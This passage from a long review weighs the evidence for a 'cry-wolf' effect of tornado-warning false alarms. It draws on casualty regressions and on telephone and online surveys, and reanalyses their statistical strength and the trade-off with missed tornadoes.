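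The six definitions help much less with confounding, since a place with a high FAR on one definition will usually have a high FAR on the others. The 2010 regression has a term for each year but none for each state, so much of its comparison is between states. Television coverage could be a confounder. Simmons and Sutter (2012), in *Broadcast Meteorology and Tornado Fatalities*, found that casualties differ systematically between television markets, and that fewer people die where stations put more into weather coverage. If stations with weak weather coverage tend to be in places with a high FAR, some of the deaths attributed to false alarms may be due to poor television coverage.

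A more convincing study would track each place over time to see whether casualties rise after a run of false alarms and fall when forecasts improve. But it would need decades of data, because so few deadly tornadoes hit any one place.

### A later model, built to value radars

The best support for the effect comes from researchers who were studying something else. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, wanted to know how much money better radar coverage would save. Better coverage improves detection and reduces false alarms, so they needed to know how each of these affects casualties. They fitted a negative binomial model to tornadoes from 1998 to 2017, counting deaths and injuries together:

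ln μ = α ln P + β ln S + γM + δF + εW + k

Here μ is the expected number of casualties, P is the number of people in the tornado's path, and S measures the tornado's energy per unit of area. M is the share of people in the path who are in mobile homes, F is the FAR in the path, and W is 1 if there was a warning and 0 if there wasn't. The other letters are coefficients.

Cho and Kurdzo estimate δ at 0.579, with a standard error of 0.159. A FAR ten points higher is therefore associated with about 6% more casualties, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 9%. A rise of 11.7 points, the standard deviation in the 2010 chapter, is associated with 7% more casualties, slightly below Sutter and Simmons's estimates.

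δ is 0.622 when estimated only from the tornadoes since October 2007, none of which were in Sutter and Simmons's data. Warnings no longer followed county lines by then, so the size of counties can't explain the result for those years.

A weakness of the model is that Cho and Kurdzo mapped the FAR only twice, once for the years before the 2007 change and once for the years after it. They therefore assign a 2008 tornado a ratio that includes warnings from as late as 2017, which its victims could not have experienced. The model measures a place's lasting tendency toward false alarms rather than its residents' recent experience.

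It also leaves out the time of day and the season, because they weren't useful for valuing radars. Places with many night-time and winter tornadoes could well have both a high FAR and high casualties. Cho and Kurdzo say the link between the FAR and casualties is likely due to a cry-wolf effect, but they didn't test that explanation against any other.

Together, the two sets of estimates make a link between the FAR and casualties fairly credible. An effect of 5% to 10% per standard deviation seems a better guess than the 29% at the top of the 2009 range. It is much less certain that the link exists because residents have stopped listening to warnings.

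### Would fewer false alarms save lives?

Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead times affect casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more missed tornadoes in exchange for fewer false alarms, or by accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed tornadoes.

In the 2010 chapter, they add that 46% of tornadoes from 2000 to 2004 had a lead time of five minutes or less. Giving all of these tornadoes the best lead time would reduce deaths by 21%. But with the technology of the day, that would have meant more false alarms, so they looked to better technology to save lives. They were more cautious in their 2011 book, saying in a passage that TraderPlanet reposted that they had "not precisely quantified" the trade-off.

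A rough calculation from later figures suggests that demanding more evidence before warning would do about three times as much harm as good. Brooks and Correia estimate that lowering the FAR by one percentage point this way lowers the detection rate by about two points. Cho and Kurdzo estimate that a one-point drop in the FAR alone reduces casualties by 0.6%, and that a warning reduces them by 55%. If three quarters of tornadoes have a warning, losing two points of detection would raise casualties by about 1.9%.

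If the FAR effect is as large as in the 2009 paper and the standard deviation is close to that in the 2010 chapter, lowering the FAR by one point reduces casualties by about 1% to 2%. The two sides then roughly cancel, consistent with Simmons and Sutter's conclusion.

This treats all missed tornadoes as equally deadly, but weak ones kill fewer people and are missed more often. In Cho and Kurdzo's data, 67% of the weakest tornadoes had a warning, compared with 95% of those rated EF3 (the third-highest grade on the newer Enhanced Fujita scale) and all 19 in the top category. If forecasters who demand more evidence before warning mostly miss weak tornadoes, very few people may die as a result. Fewer false alarms could then be worth the extra misses, but the casualty models don't show whether they are.

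The Weather Service came close to running the experiment in 2012, when it apparently raised its threshold for issuing tornado warnings after calls for fewer false alarms followed the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011. In Brooks and Correia's figures, the share of tornadoes with a warning before touchdown fell from 70% in 2011 to 63% in 2012 and 47% in 2014. The FAR also fell, while forecasters' underlying skill stayed about the same. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which had faced no such pressure, showed little or no change. Most of the additional tornadoes missed were weak, rated EF0 or EF1.

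Brooks and Correia did not look at casualties, and casualty totals would be unlikely to show an effect. Detection, including warnings issued while a tornado was already on the ground, averaged about 75% from 2008 to 2011 and 65% from 2012 to 2016. By Cho and Kurdzo's estimates, that drop alone would raise casualties by about 9%. If the two-for-one exchange held, the FAR probably fell by about six points, which would lower casualties by 3% or 4%.

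Deaths would rise by about 5% on net, or less if the extra misses were harmless. Sutter and Simmons report an average of roughly 60 deaths a year for 1996 to 2006, so a 5% rise would mean three more deaths a year, whereas a single bad tornado can kill 30 people.

One local office reduced false alarms without missing a larger share of tornadoes. According to the National Weather Service's *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011*, forecasters in Birmingham, Alabama, studied which rotating storms produce tornadoes. The share of their warnings that were false alarms fell from 83.0% between October 2007 and March 2011 to 58.3% between May 2011 and May 2014. The share of tornadoes they warned of was 70.6% in both periods. The number of false alarms fell more steeply, from about ten a month to two.

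This is about as large an improvement as any community is likely to see. It should reduce casualties by about 13%, according to Cho and Kurdzo's estimates. But Birmingham's area had only 94 tornadoes in the later period, and only one or two of them would have been deadly at the national rate, so a 13% change would be impossible to detect. The outbreak of April 2011 may also have made local people more careful, regardless of what forecasters did. A survey would have been needed to find out whether residents had become more willing to shelter.

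## Surveys matched to county false alarm records

Two research teams have asked people what they did when a tornado threatened, then looked up how often recent tornado warnings in each person's county had been false. These surveys test the cry-wolf effect more directly than casualty records do, because they record what each person remembers doing.

Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with a higher false alarm ratio (FAR) were less likely to act, but Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link.

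### Interviews within a month of the storm

Trainor and colleagues ran their survey from the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center between 2008 and 2010. In the first week of each round, a team member searched news reports and warnings for a county with a recent tornado or tornado warning. Interviewers then spent two weeks calling random landline numbers there, so every respondent was describing an event from the past month. The interview had 120 questions and took 34 minutes on average.

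The team covered 17 events and completed 804 interviews, with 17 to 91 per event. To work this fast, they called each number at most four times, and the response rate was only 11%. Of the respondents, 66% were women and 31% were over 65, although only 13% of residents in these counties were that old.

For each county, the team calculated the average FAR over the three years ending with the year of the event. The official records they used began in October 2007, so the period must have been shorter for the earliest events. The team then tested whether people in counties with a higher FAR were less likely to have done something to protect themselves.

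### What people call a false alarm

Interviewers also asked people what a false alarm is and typed their replies word for word. Three coders sorted the answers into six groups.

| What the respondent meant by a false alarm | Share |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen as predicted | 41.1% |
| A warning with no good reason behind it | 35.2% |
| Didn't know, or gave no meaningful answer | 8.5% |
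| A siren test, a malfunction or a wrong button | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing | 2.3% |

Over 80% of respondents understood that a false alarm is a predicted event that doesn't occur. Many people's definitions also dealt with blame, which the official definition leaves out. Some were forgiving and said that weathermen aren't perfect, or gave the example of a funnel cloud that never touched down. Others thought of a spotter who imagined a tornado, and a few said that forecasters had lied to them.

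This supports Barnes and colleagues' argument that scoring every warning as a hit or a false alarm is too crude. A third of the public seems to use "false alarm" only for warnings that should not have been issued, and very few of the false alarms in the official records fit that definition. However, how people defined a false alarm did not significantly predict whether they acted on the warning.

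### How common people think false alarms are

Interviewers asked respondents how frequent false alarms were in their area, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), and 64.8% answered 1 or 2. The actual false alarm ratio (FAR) was above 50% in most of these areas. Trainor and colleagues conclude that people think the FAR is much lower than it is.

That doesn't quite follow, because the question was about frequency and the FAR is a proportion. If a county gets one tornado warning a year and it is always false, the FAR is 100%, but a resident who says false alarms are rare is correct. The low ratings may also reflect the timing, as the team acknowledges, because most respondents had just lived through a warning that came true.

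The ratings were almost unrelated to the official records. The correlation between a county's FAR and its residents' ratings was 0.075, so the FAR accounts for about half of one percent of the variation. In a regression that included other factors, the coefficient on the FAR was 0.006 with a standard error of 0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, people with more trust in their local weather providers thought that false alarms were less common. This could mean that trust makes people forgiving, or that people who have noticed few false alarms have more trust.

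### Less action where the FAR was higher

The main result of Trainor and colleagues comes from a logistic regression, which models the log odds that a person acted. Besides the county's FAR, the model also included age, sex, race, children at home, a family emergency plan, past experience of tornadoes, trust, the perceived frequency of false alarms, and the number of tornadoes in the county. The coefficient on the county's FAR was −0.020 per percentage point, with a standard error of 0.007. A FAR ten points higher therefore multiplies the odds of acting by e^(−0.020 × 10), or 0.82. If 60% of people would act at one FAR, about 55% would act at a FAR ten points higher.

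People were more likely to act if they had children at home or a family plan, and each factor was associated with a larger difference than a ten-point change in FAR. The odds of acting were less than half as high for people without a plan as for people with one.

The team also split the responses into doing nothing, looking for information or protecting property, and taking shelter. Relative to doing nothing, the coefficient per point of FAR was −0.049 (standard error 0.012) for taking shelter and −0.027 (standard error 0.011) for looking for information or protecting property. So where the FAR was higher, people were less likely to act, and those who did act were more likely to look for information or protect property instead of taking shelter.

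The published correlations imply that about 37% of respondents in this comparison sheltered, 47% looked for information or protected property, and 16% did nothing. Starting from those shares, the coefficients imply that a FAR 20 points higher would reduce sheltering to about 24%, a serious loss if the effect is real. But the group that did nothing, which is the baseline for both coefficients, probably contained only about 50 people.

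The actual FAR predicted behavior, but people's own ratings of false alarms did not. This is odd if people stop responding because they notice false alarms and come to expect them. They acted as if they knew their county's record but couldn't report it. They may have picked up a general sense of how seriously to take warnings without counting false alarms. Local officials who are wary of false alarms may also be giving them a weaker message. Or the FAR may only be correlated with something else that affects how people respond.

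Differences between the storms may explain some of the differences in how people responded. Some respondents had been through an EF4 tornado, the second-highest grade. In Denver and Tulsa the warning was a false alarm, and in the Bronx a tornado struck without a warning. People have much more reason to shelter if they can see or hear a tornado, but the regression doesn't control for the storm's strength, the time of day, or whether a tornado occurred.

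This matters because the FAR covers the year of the event and so would normally include the event's own warning. Suppose a county had three other warnings in the period, all false. If a tornado follows the fourth, the county's FAR is 75%, and if not, it is 100%. The tornado would both lower the FAR and prompt people to take shelter, so a lower FAR would be associated with more sheltering even if past false alarms had no effect on how people responded. Trainor and colleagues called their result the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the FAR and protective behavior, but urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

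### Four online surveys in the Southeast

Lim and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, had a much larger sample. In July and August 2016, the survey company Qualtrics recruited people in 12 southeastern states for four online surveys, two for mobile home residents. The paper's abstract gives 4,162 participants, and 4,049 remained after the team removed people who answered suspiciously fast or slowly. About a third lived in Florida.

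The team used each person's zip code to find their county, then calculated the county's FAR from July 2011 to July 2016. It averaged about 87%, above the 69% that *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (2025) gives for all US tornado warnings. Part of the gap may come from the unit of measurement, since one warning can cover parts of several counties while the tornado touches only one. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where no tornado warning had come true in those five years.

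Respondents' perceptions did not track the actual false alarm rate (FAR) in their county. When asked how frequent false alarms were, on a scale from 0 to 100, they gave an average of 39, which Lim and colleagues treat as a perceived FAR of 39%. The correlation between perceived and actual FAR was 0.013 in the first pair of surveys and 0.009 in the second. Each calculation included about 1,900 people, so even a weak link should have been visible.

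The actual FAR did not predict whether people had acted on an alert either. The odds ratio, which compares a county where no warnings came true with one where all did, was 1.76 in the first pair of surveys and 1.34 in the second. Neither ratio is statistically significant, and both point toward slightly more action where false alarms were more common. The number of tornado warnings in the county and living in a mobile home also made no significant difference.

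Perceived FAR did predict action, but in the opposite direction from the cry-wolf effect. Each extra point on the 100-point scale went with about 0.8% higher odds of having acted. Each extra point of perceived accuracy also went with 1.4% to 1.7% higher odds. It makes little sense for people to act more both because they think warnings are often false and because they think warnings are accurate.

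The problem is probably in the measures. If people understood both questions as intended, those who thought false alarms were common should have rated accuracy low, and the correlation should have been strongly negative. It was 0.079 in the first pair of surveys and 0.033 in the second. It seems to be a coincidence that the average answers, 39 for false alarms and 64 for accuracy, look complementary, because people who gave one a high score didn't tend to give the other a low score. Lim and colleagues suggest that people think of the two as separate topics. People who follow the weather closely may also hear more alerts of every kind, score both questions higher, and be more likely to act. Some people may simply give high scores whatever the question.

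For these reasons, the finding that people who perceive more false alarms take more action is weak evidence that false alarms do any good. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) surveyed 640 undergraduates at a large university in Nebraska. Lim and colleagues report that this survey found the opposite: students who perceived a higher FAR were less likely to seek shelter.

### What people say false alarms do to them

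Lim and colleagues also asked directly how people react to false alarms. The table shows how many agreed with each statement.

| After a false alarm, I am more likely to… | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Listen to future warnings and follow directions | 57.9% |
| Look for more information before deciding whether to act | 55% |
| Prepare for the next warning | 49.5% |
| Share future warnings | 49.1% |
| Be critical of future warnings | 44.3% |
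| Second-guess future warnings | 38.3% |

Few people like to admit in a survey that they would ignore a tornado warning, and people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Five of the six statements had an average score above the midpoint, including statements about both listening to warnings and being critical of them. The answers are therefore weak evidence of what people would do, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the public is fed up.

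The 55% who would look for more information are more worrying, because checking takes time. The telephone interviews showed a shift from sheltering to checking in counties with a higher FAR. A survey that counts any action as a response would miss this shift.

People's feelings about false alarms were mostly positive. On a five-point scale, relief was 1.63 points higher after a false alarm than during a warning, and gratitude was 1.38 points higher. Anger didn't change. Relief and gratitude are to be expected from people whose homes were spared, whereas a false alarm in the laboratory mainly interrupts participants or wastes their play money.

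Some people did have past false alarms in mind when they didn't act, though. Respondents could give several reasons for not acting during a past tornado: 1,341 said they hadn't believed the storm was a threat, 868 said a previous experience indicated they were not in danger, and 459 said they hadn't believed the alert was accurate. The 868 could include people who had ignored a warning before and been fine, as well as people who had sheltered unnecessarily.

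### The two results on one scale

The two teams report their results in different units, which makes the conflict look stranger than it is. The table shows both sets of results as odds ratios for a given rise in the FAR, with the ratios and their intervals calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

| Survey and outcome | Ten points more FAR | 95% interval | 20 points more FAR |
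|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, any action against none | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Telephone, shelter against nothing | 0.61 | 0.48 to 0.78 | 0.375 |
| Online, first pair, any action against none | 1.06 | 0.97 to 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Online, second pair, any action against none | 1.03 | 0.94 to 1.13 | 1.06 |

Strict probability matching gives an odds ratio of 0.375 when the FAR rises from 60% to 80%. The telephone survey's ratio for taking any action is 0.67, a much smaller drop in the odds.

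Its ratio for shelter equals the figure for probability matching, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratio compares people who sheltered with people who did nothing. It leaves out the nearly half of respondents who did something in between. If the comparison includes everyone who didn't shelter, the ratio is about 0.55. Probability matching concerns whether people respond, so 0.55 and 0.67 are the fairer figures to compare with it.

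Matching predicts responses even less well in the Southeast. A 20-point rise there might take the average FAR from 77% to 97%. Strict matchers would then respond to 3% of warnings instead of 23%, an odds ratio of about 0.10, and the 30% of respondents in counties with a FAR of 100% would never respond. The lowest odds ratio consistent with either pair of online surveys is about 0.88 for a 20-point rise, so these households were not matching as the students did with cockpit alarms.

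The telephone result fits the casualty records. Cho and Kurdzo link a ten-point rise in FAR to 6% more casualties. If 60% of people shelter and sheltering removes 70% of their risk, sheltering would have to fall to 55% to produce that increase. The resulting odds ratio is 0.82, close to the telephone result. However, other reasonable percentages would give a different ratio, and the two estimates could share a bias because both compare places with different FARs.

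The confidence intervals for the effect on taking any action don't overlap between the telephone survey and the first pair of online surveys. If the published standard errors are right, the telephone and online surveys can't be measuring the same effect, but there are good reasons to doubt those standard errors.

### Seventeen events

The telephone survey has 804 respondents but at most 17 different values of the FAR, because everyone interviewed about an event lived in the same county. People who went through the same storm also saw the same sky and heard the same sirens, so an extra interview in the same county adds less information than one about a different storm. Trainor and colleagues report ordinary logistic regressions and don't mention adjusting for this.

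A standard formula shows how much it could matter. Let m be the number of respondents per event, and ρ the intra-event correlation, meaning the share of the unexplained variation in people's responses that comes from differences between events. For a predictor that is the same for everyone in an event, the standard error should grow by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The survey averaged 47 respondents per event. There is no published estimate of ρ, the correlation between responses within an event, but 0.05 would not be unusual. At that value, standard errors grow by a factor of √(1 + 46 × 0.05), or about 1.8. The standard error for any action rises from 0.007 to about 0.013, and the 95% interval for ten points of FAR widens to between 0.64 and 1.05. The result is no longer statistically significant because the interval includes 1.

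This is somewhat too harsh, because the regressions didn't use all 804 people. The published fit statistics (a chi-square of 56.156 and a Cox and Snell R² of 0.142) imply that the regression for any action included only about 370, probably because it excluded anyone who had skipped a question. With 22 people per event, the factor is 1.4 and the interval is 0.67 to 1.00, on the edge of significance.

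The shelter result holds up better. It stays significant with either number of people per event, but with 47 per event it would lose significance if ρ were 0.1. The events ranged from false alarms to violent tornadoes, so ρ could easily be that high.

Widening the intervals accounts only for chance. If a visibly approaching tornado made people in some counties more likely to shelter and also lowered their county's FAR, the estimate would be biased no matter how many people the team interviewed.

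### A dozen warnings per county

The online surveys have plenty of counties, but not much information about each one. The average respondent's county had 12.6 tornado warnings in five years. With so few warnings, a county's FAR depends heavily on luck. If every county had the same underlying FAR of 87.3%, the ratios calculated from 12.6 warnings would still vary, with a variance of

0.873 × 0.127 ÷ 12.6 = 0.0088

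The actual variance was 0.149², or 0.0222, so roughly 40% of the variation in FAR between respondents' counties may be sampling noise. Noise in a predictor shrinks its estimated effect toward zero, here to about 60% of the true effect. The regression also has a term for each state, which removes any real differences between states but leaves the noise. If the state terms removed half of the real variation, the estimate would shrink to about 43% of the true effect.

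Yet this isn't enough to explain the conflict. If the true odds ratio for ten points were 0.82, as in the telephone survey, the online surveys should have found about 0.89 with the noise alone, or 0.92 with the state terms as well. The first pair's interval starts at 0.97 and the second pair's at 0.94, so both exclude these values. A true odds ratio of 0.94, near the weak end of the telephone survey's interval, would appear as about 0.97 and could go undetected.

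It is also debatable whether chance variation in a county's record should count as noise. If three warnings in a row happened to be false, residents still experienced three false alarms, and the cry-wolf effect is supposed to depend on that experience. But a county's FAR is a poor measure of any one household's experience. If each warning covers about a quarter of a county, a typical house in these surveys was under only three tornado warnings in five years. At a FAR of 87%, the chance that all three were false is two in three. Many households in better-than-average counties would therefore have had the same run of false alarms as households in the worst ones.

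The behavior that Lim and colleagues measured is also loosely connected to the FAR. They asked whether people had received a watch or warning about a past tornado, and whether they had then done something physical, like going to a safe place or collecting supplies. Some respondents may have been describing what they did during a watch, when it's sensible to collect supplies but not yet necessary to shelter. Respondents in counties with a FAR of 100% can't have been describing a tornado that struck their county after a correct warning in those five years. They must have been remembering an older event, a storm somewhere else, a tornado that came without a warning, or perhaps a false alarm. The telephone interviews had faults, but they were about a known event in the previous month.

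These findings make a strong cry-wolf effect unlikely in the Southeast, and the evidence for one elsewhere comes from only 17 storms. Once the telephone survey's intervals are widened, both studies are compatible with no effect, or with one that lowers the odds of acting by about 5% for every ten-point increase in FAR. If the effect were that size, even the 25-point reduction in FAR in Birmingham, Alabama, would raise the share of people who act from 60% to only about 63%.

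Lim and colleagues conclude that forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning should issue it. Their results give this some support, since they show no sign that one more false alarm would much reduce later response. But the researchers couldn't tell whether people had sheltered in time, or had sheltered at all instead of collecting supplies.

### Later evidence

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated either study with better data, and the existence of the cry-wolf effect is still unsettled. *Socio-meteorology*, a 2021 paper on flood warnings, presents the two results together and calls the effect's existence "still debatable". Harvey and Sharpe, in *Using the Tornado Tales Survey to Measure Warning Reception and Response*, likewise describe the influence of false alarms on sheltering as an open question.

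Harvey and Sharpe's data come from an online form where anyone can report what they did during a tornado or a warning. They compared 145 reports from three night-time or evening events in Kansas, Missouri and Oklahoma in 2022 and 2023. Fewer people received a warning in the early-morning event, but among those who did, about the same proportion took protective action in all three events. Harvey and Sharpe suggest that complacency was not an issue and that the difficulty was getting warnings to people who were asleep. However, people who fill in a form about tornadoes are probably more interested in weather than most, "monitoring the situation" counted as protective action, and the comparison didn't include the local FAR.

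In *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) instead interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck southern Georgia on January 22, 2017. The local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings for the region that day, so people could have grown tired of them. But the survivors described following the threat closely and changing their plans as it developed. Many had nowhere safe to go. Most of the deaths were in two manufactured-home parks, and neither had a storm shelter.

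Interviews with twenty-three survivors can't show how the public at large behaves, and the people who died might have given different accounts. But the interviews point to a weakness in both surveys, because neither regression included whether people had a safe place to go. In a survey, someone who stays in a mobile home because the nearest shelter is too far away looks the same as someone who has stopped believing the forecasters. If shelters are scarcer where the FAR is high, this alone could produce an apparent cry-wolf effect.

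A better study would use people's addresses to count the warnings that covered their homes, and would interview the same people after several warnings, some of them false alarms. Trainor and colleagues called for repeated measurements of this kind in 2015, as did Lim and colleagues in 2019.

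## Surveys of perceived accuracy, trust and intended response

Most accounts of the cry-wolf effect assume that it works through trust. People experience false alarms, come to think the warnings are inaccurate, lose trust in the forecasters and then respond less to the next warning. The county surveys mainly compared the local false alarm record with what people did. Other surveys cover perceived accuracy and trust, but many asked people how they would respond to a hypothetical warning.

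Some researchers assume that false alarms reduce trust and that reduced trust weakens response. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper on flood warnings, models a community's trust as a function of the forecasters' recent successes and failures. The model's cry-wolf effect follows from that assumption, so it is not evidence that real communities behave this way.

### A survey that tested the whole chain

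Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) tested each step with a large regional survey in *False Alarms and Missed Events*. Their 2013 conference paper of the same name describes a September 2012 internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone parts of the US, with a sample balanced to match the census.

The team measured how accurate people thought the warning system was, how much they trusted the National Weather Service (NWS), and whether they would take protective action in response to a hypothetical tornado warning. They matched the answers to the agency's archives of warnings and tornadoes to test whether people who thought the system made many errors had actually experienced more.

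People who thought the warnings were accurate trusted the NWS more, and people who trusted it more were more likely to say they would act. Perceived accuracy depended partly on the warnings' actual record and partly on people's knowledge and demographic characteristics. Liu, Egnoto and Lim (2019) summarise the results in *How Mobile Home Residents Understand and Respond to Tornado Warnings*, reporting that people exposed to relatively frequent false alarms and missed tornadoes saw the system as less accurate, trusted the NWS less and were less inclined to act.

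Each link between false alarms and response has some support, but modest links can still combine into a very small effect. Suppose that each of the three links is a correlation of 0.3, which is respectable for survey answers. If trust is the only route from false alarms to behavior, the correlation between false alarms and response is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. If 60% of people normally respond, a rise of one standard deviation in false alarms would then lower that share by only about 1.3 percentage points. This is close to the small effect that the two county surveys can't rule out.

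The true effect could be larger, because noise in survey answers makes links look weaker than they are. False alarms could also change behavior without changing trust, for example by making it a habit to do nothing when a warning comes.

The link from actual false alarms to perceived inaccuracy is the most doubtful, since the county surveys found almost no relationship between the actual and perceived false alarm ratio (FAR). The results may differ because Ripberger and colleagues asked about accuracy in general, which includes missed tornadoes. People probably remember a tornado that came without warning better than they remember the share of warnings that were false alarms.

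Even a perfect archive wouldn't fully capture what people think they experienced. In *Thinking Outside the Polygon*, Krocak, Ernst and colleagues (2020) asked Oklahomans after two storms whether they had been under a tornado warning, then compared the answers with the warned areas. Some people outside those areas wrongly believed they had been warned, especially if they were nearby or under another type of warning, such as a severe thunderstorm warning. The conference version describes such mistakes as "surprisingly common". When no tornado came, some of these people may have remembered a false alarm, although the NWS hadn't issued a tornado warning for their location.

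### False alarms against missed tornadoes

According to Lim and colleagues, Ripberger and colleagues found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes contribute to lower trust. It matters which lowers trust more, because forecasters can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

Brooks and Correia estimate that reducing FAR by one point lowers detection by two points. In the earlier example of 100 warnings, with 75 false alarms and 10 missed tornadoes, a slightly higher threshold would therefore avoid about eight false alarms for each additional tornado missed. Raising the threshold would protect trust only if a missed tornado damages trust less than about eight times as much as a false alarm does.

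Residents could be either more or less aware of missed tornadoes than of false alarms. A missed tornado that destroys homes will be on the news across the state, while a false alarm mostly affects people in the warned area. But many missed tornadoes are weak and hit nobody, and residents may never hear about them.

When asked directly, most people prefer false alarms to missed tornadoes. In *Establishing a Baseline*, Silva, Ripberger and colleagues (2017) explained the trade-off to 2,009 US adults in an online survey in June 2017. About 59% wanted forecasters to put more weight on limiting missed tornadoes. A large minority, 41%, wanted more weight on limiting false alarms, and one in five respondents wanted forecasters to keep false alarms to a minimum. About 63% thought that forecasters already leaned toward limiting missed tornadoes, so there was little demand overall for a change.

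### Students in Nebraska and Texas, and residents of Austin

Three smaller surveys covered false alarms more directly, and their results conflict. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke found that Nebraska undergraduates who perceived a higher FAR were less likely to shelter. Students also commonly confirmed the danger before sheltering, and some said they would never shelter during a warning.

Jauernic and Van Den Broeke also found that local folklore about tornadoes led students to think the city was at less risk than the surrounding countryside. Someone who believes this will probably expect most warnings for the city to be false and see little point in sheltering, however accurate past warnings have been. The belief could therefore produce a link between perceived FAR and sheltering without any cry-wolf effect.

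International students were more likely to seek shelter at first than students who grew up in Nebraska. A cry-wolf effect could explain this if the international students had experienced fewer false alarms, but they may just have been more frightened by an unfamiliar danger. They also had more trouble choosing the safest action.

Lindell, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptions and expected immediate reactions to tornado warning polygons*, showed 155 people 15 hypothetical warnings, each drawn as a shape on a map. For each map, participants rated how likely a tornado was to strike their location and how likely they were to take each of nine actions, from carrying on as normal to driving somewhere safer. The participants were students at Texas A&M University, according to *Individuals' Responses to Tornado Warning Polygons* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2016), which describes the experiment.

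Students who had experienced more false alarms said they were slightly less likely to shelter immediately, but the correlation was not statistically significant. Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that false alarms tend to reduce sheltering, but the result is too weak to support that conclusion. With 155 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.16 in size to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but the result is also consistent with no effect.

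The clearer result was that students expected to shelter more when they thought a strike was more likely. This suggests that false alarms could weaken response without reducing trust, because people could think forecasters are honest and competent and still learn that a tornado rarely hits them after a warning.

In *Decision making by Austin, Texas, residents in hypothetical tornado scenarios*, Schultz and colleagues (2010) analysed 519 surveys from people who lived in floodplains. According to the abstract, 86% were not concerned that a limited number of false alarms or close calls would reduce their confidence in future warnings.

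The Austin result is weak evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because people had to predict how their own confidence would change. The question also covered only a "limited number" of false alarms, and most people will tolerate a few.

### High trust and an overestimate of accuracy

Trust in the NWS was high in the 2017 national survey, despite false alarms. About 75% of adults had high or complete trust in its severe weather information, compared with 60% for emergency managers and 56% for local television stations. Only 3% had low or no trust in the NWS. Its rating was also high for a federal agency, since 54% of respondents rated their trust in the federal government below the midpoint of the scale.

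People don't seem to know that the FAR is 70%, so this result doesn't show that they tolerate it. When asked how likely a tornado is in the warned area, they gave an average of 55%, which implies a FAR of 45%. They also seemed to misunderstand how small a tornado is. People asked about the chance of a tornado within 15 miles of them gave an average of 55%, and those asked about one mile gave 47%, though the real chance within a mile must be far lower.

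It is hard to say how people would respond if they learned the true figure. Most cost-loss choosers would still shelter, but probability matchers would shelter much less often.

Using the same southeastern surveys as Lim and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that mobile home residents perceived slightly fewer false alarms than people in fixed homes (35.6 against 38.6 on a scale of 0 to 100) but had less trust in government warnings (4.67 against 5.03 on a seven-point scale). This goes against the idea that perceiving more false alarms lowers trust. It also goes against some researchers' suggestion that mobile home residents prepare poorly for tornadoes because they have experienced too many false alarms.

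Both differences are statistically significant but small, at about a tenth and a quarter of a standard deviation. They don't refute the chain, since people who see more false alarms could still have less trust within each group. The trust question, whether the government would give as much warning as it could, is also an awkward test of the cry-wolf effect, because someone could answer no for fear of a late warning or none at all. Still, false alarms can't explain the difference in trust between the two groups. Access to adequate shelter might, since mobile home residents rated theirs at 3.3 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for everyone else.

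### What people plan and what they do

Respondents to the 2017 national survey reported what they did during their last tornado warning and what they planned to do during the next one. The table combines sheltering in the safest part of the building, in a storm shelter inside it, and in a safer building nearby.

| Response | Last warning | Next warning, at home by day | Next warning, at home at night |
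|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as normal | 13% | 6% | 7% |
| Monitor the situation without sheltering | 59% | 47% | 36% |
| Shelter | 23% | 41% | 50% |

People planned to shelter about twice as often as they remembered sheltering. The groups aren't quite the same, because the first column covers only people who remembered a warning and were indoors at the time, while the questions about plans were answered by the whole sample, including the 35% who couldn't recall ever receiving a warning. Even so, 54% of all respondents agreed that they *always* take protective action when there is a tornado warning. Some of them must count watching television as protective action or overestimate how often they act.

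There are good reasons for such a gap. Survey respondents have certainly received the warning, and they can say they would shelter without having to do it. In a real storm, people may be asleep or cooking dinner when the warning is issued, and they can look out of the window and decide that the danger is somewhere else. Sheltering also takes effort, such as carrying a sleeping child downstairs.

Asking people about hypothetical warnings could bias estimates of the cry-wolf effect in either direction. Respondents may imagine that the tornado is real and disregard past false alarms, in which case the survey would understate the effect. But people who distrust the NWS might say they would do nothing because they are annoyed, even though they would take shelter if the sirens sounded. The survey would then overstate the effect.

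People may also plan to do something dangerous. Nearly half of the Austin respondents said they would shelter under a highway overpass if they saw a tornado while driving, which is unsafe. About 42% of the mobile home residents in the Southeast thought people in a mobile home should go to a hallway, bathroom or closet, when they should leave for a sturdy building nearby. Counting these answers as a willingness to shelter will overstate how well people would protect themselves.

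Intentions also depend on wording. *Assessing public perception and response to tornado emergencies in the southeastern U.S* (Othling, 2026) compared ordinary tornado warnings with tornado emergencies, the most severe alerts, which the NWS reserves for rare and especially dangerous tornadoes. People considered an emergency more urgent and were more likely to say they would shelter immediately, although only 16.6% could define the term accurately. Previous experience of tornadoes made very little difference. Answers about a hypothetical warning may therefore reflect its wording more than people's experience of false alarms.

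### Does distrust come first?

A single survey can't show whether false alarms reduce trust or whether distrust makes people remember more false alarms. Suppose two neighbours have been under the same five warnings, one of which came before a tornado in the next town. The neighbour who trusts the NWS remembers four false alarms and a close call, while the neighbour who distrusts it remembers five false alarms. In a survey, the neighbour who reports more false alarms would also report less trust, even though both had been under the same warnings.

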